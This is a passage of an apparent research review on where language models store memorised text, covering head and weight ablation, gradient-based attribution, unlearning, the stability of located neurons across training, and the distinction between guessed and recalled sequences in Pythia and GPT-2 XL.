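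One attention head in a low layer attends mainly to rare, distinctive words, and changing such a word can stop the model from reciting a memorised passage. In one paragraph, the word "email" appeared about 20 tokens before the continuation began, and replacing it with a random token reduced the number of correct tokens in the continuation by 45. The head may therefore help the model identify the passage without storing the words that follow.

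Stoehr and colleagues also trained the model to forget memorised paragraphs while keeping its predictions on other text. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients reduced recitation more, and affected other text less, than changing all the weights. Changing a random 0.1% didn't work, whereas Lee and colleagues had found that randomly chosen output vectors worked as well as located ones. But Stoehr and colleagues chose the weights that would change the training objective fastest and then trained for only ten steps, which favours those weights even if the model stores the paragraph elsewhere.

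Eichin and colleagues used the history of training instead. At a series of saved versions of the Pythia models, they simulated a training update that included a memorised sequence and split the resulting fall in its loss among the weights. The contribution of weight $j$ is roughly

$$g_j \, u_j$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged over the update, and $u_j$ is the amount the update subtracts from the weight. A large product means that learning the sequence worked partly through that weight. The sequences' own updates helped them most in the lower layers and in the feed-forward blocks, as the premise would suggest.

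In the causal test, attention appeared to matter more. Setting the top 0.002% of Pythia-1B's weights (about 20,000) to zero stopped the recitation of practically all 64 memorised sequences, while the loss on sequences it had not memorised changed by less than 0.1. Most of the zeroed weights were in attention layers. In models with up to a billion weights, intervening on a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

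If changing one short list of weights stops the model from reciting dozens of different passages, those weights are unlikely to be where it stores each passage. They more plausibly belong to a mechanism the passages share, such as one that picks up cues from the prefix. The feed-forward neurons that produce the words could remain intact but receive the wrong input. The test is also strict, since one wrong token in 32 counts as a failed recitation.

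In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained on/off switches to find attention heads that GPT-2 XL could do without on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed 729 of the model's 1,200 heads without looking at memorised text. The number of sequences the model reproduced for 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473. Perplexity on held-out WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16, perhaps partly because the switches had been fitted to the same kind of text.

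Removing 729 random heads cut recitation further, to 330 sequences, but raised perplexity to 146.82. Recitation is evidently easy to disrupt, and the selected heads differ from random ones in that removing them does little harm to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Choosing heads with a different benchmark gave a different set, but removing those also reduced recitation sharply. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorisation is distributed across the attention mechanism.

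Their measurements also show how a model can fail to recite memorised text but still predict other text. In Pythia-2.8B, the model's first choice led its second by an average of 8.79 on memorised text, compared with 2.01 on other text. After they removed 396 of its 1,024 attention heads, the lead fell to 3.60 on memorised text but only to 1.86 on other text. Attention apparently provides much of the model's unusual confidence when it recites, although feed-forward neurons may still supply the words.

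### Passages that the model works out

For some passages there may be no stored copy to find. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, trained image-recognition networks on maps of the attention between tokens in three Pythia models. The networks had to sort 64-token sequences into categories, and the researchers looked for the set of categories that they could tell apart most reliably. The best set had three:

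- sequences the model had not memorised
- "guessed" sequences, whose second half mostly follows from the first through repetition or a regular pattern
- "recalled" sequences, meaning all other memorised ones

The networks scored at least 89.0% for each of these categories, on a measure that penalises both missed members and wrongly included ones. An older scheme, which had a separate category for sequences memorised after only a few appearances, had a lowest score of 64.7%.

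Guessed sequences had distinctive attention patterns in the lower layers, often between repeated parts of the text, while recalled ones had them in the top layers, where each token attended to the few before it. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the paragraphs Stoehr and colleagues had used were computer code, so the low-layer head may matter mostly for text with regular syntax. This evidence is indirect, because a pattern that identifies a category need not cause the recitation, and the researchers did not test this by switching off parts of the model.

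If a model guesses a passage from its pattern, the neurons it uses would presumably support any text with the same pattern. Chang and colleagues' filter for the Pythia passages excludes simple repetition but not every template. Their GPT-2 XL collection includes 11 ordered lists and nine pieces of code, and the model may complete some of these largely from general knowledge or syntax.

Recalling a memorised passage may also depend on general language ability. According to Dentan and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that certain words in the prefix act as triggers. In the lower layers, the model's state at those words already encodes some influential tokens of the suffix, and ordinary language modelling fills in the rest. If so, a 48-token suffix could consist of a few stored tokens and many predicted ones. An attribution method would correctly credit the neurons that produce both, but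 only the neurons for the stored tokens could be specific to the passage.

### Whether a location lasts

A list of neurons describes one version of a model, and developers often train models further after release. Chen and colleagues found that feed-forward components changed less than attention, but that the important components changed even for tasks the models had already mastered.

The researchers also located 800 components for a task and trained only those. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model but no better than training 800 random components. Training the components located after an ordinary training run worked much better, so the original location was correct for the original model but a poor predictor of where learning would take place. The located components had a small advantage when the aim was to make a model forget facts about biology: the model answered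 73.6% of the questions wrongly, compared with 71.6% for random components.

These components were whole weight matrices, so the neurons behind one passage may behave differently. Such drift also wouldn't matter if the neurons were deleted immediately, because zero ablation acts on the same version of the model that the method examined. It would matter if a developer reused an old list of neurons on a newer version, or located neurons to retrain them.

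Eichin and colleagues stopped recitation in the finished Pythia-1B by zeroing weights chosen with scores computed after only 2,000 training steps, although they had to zero ten times as many weights as with later scores. This suggests that at least part of the mechanism for recitation settles early in pretraining, but many passages share that part.

A model can forget a memorised passage that stops appearing in its training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found this in *Hubble* by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions at different stages of training. They also trained pairs of models on the same data, except that only one of each pair saw the inserted material. To test directly whether locations last, one could locate an inserted passage in these models at several points in training, compare the lists of neurons, and use the model that never saw the passage as a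 control.

### The case for partial localisation

Some neurons can matter far more to one memorised passage than to others, despite drift and even if every neuron has several uses. In the deletion test, removing random neurons had almost no effect, but removing 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-2.8B, selected using integrated gradients, reduced accuracy on the target passage over 18 times as much as on the average other memorised passage.

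Targeted deletion is strong evidence for that weaker claim, but it can happen without exclusive neurons. In the example with six passages, removing K and L erases all of the first passage and an average of 40% of the others, although no neuron belongs to only one passage. With less overlap, the difference between the first passage and the others would be greater, and there might still be no exclusive neurons.

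The results of Chang and colleagues also suggest that specificity declines further down the list. With Hard Concrete on Pythia-6.9B, removing 0.1% of neurons reduces accuracy on the target 7.7 times as much as on other passages, but removing 0.5% reduces it only 3.9 times as much. Integrated gradients shows a smaller decline on both Pythia models and none on GPT-2 XL. The decline may partly occur because the target has fewer correct tokens left to lose. The first neurons on the list may also be fairly specific, while erasing the target more thoroughly requires removing neurons that other passages depend on.

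How precisely a memorised sequence can be localised probably depends on the text. Integrated gradients succeeded with random strings, which suggests that a password or an access key, which shares little with ordinary language, may be easier to remove cleanly than a poem or a news story. A mailing address is probably in between, because it shares its format, but not its details, with many other addresses.
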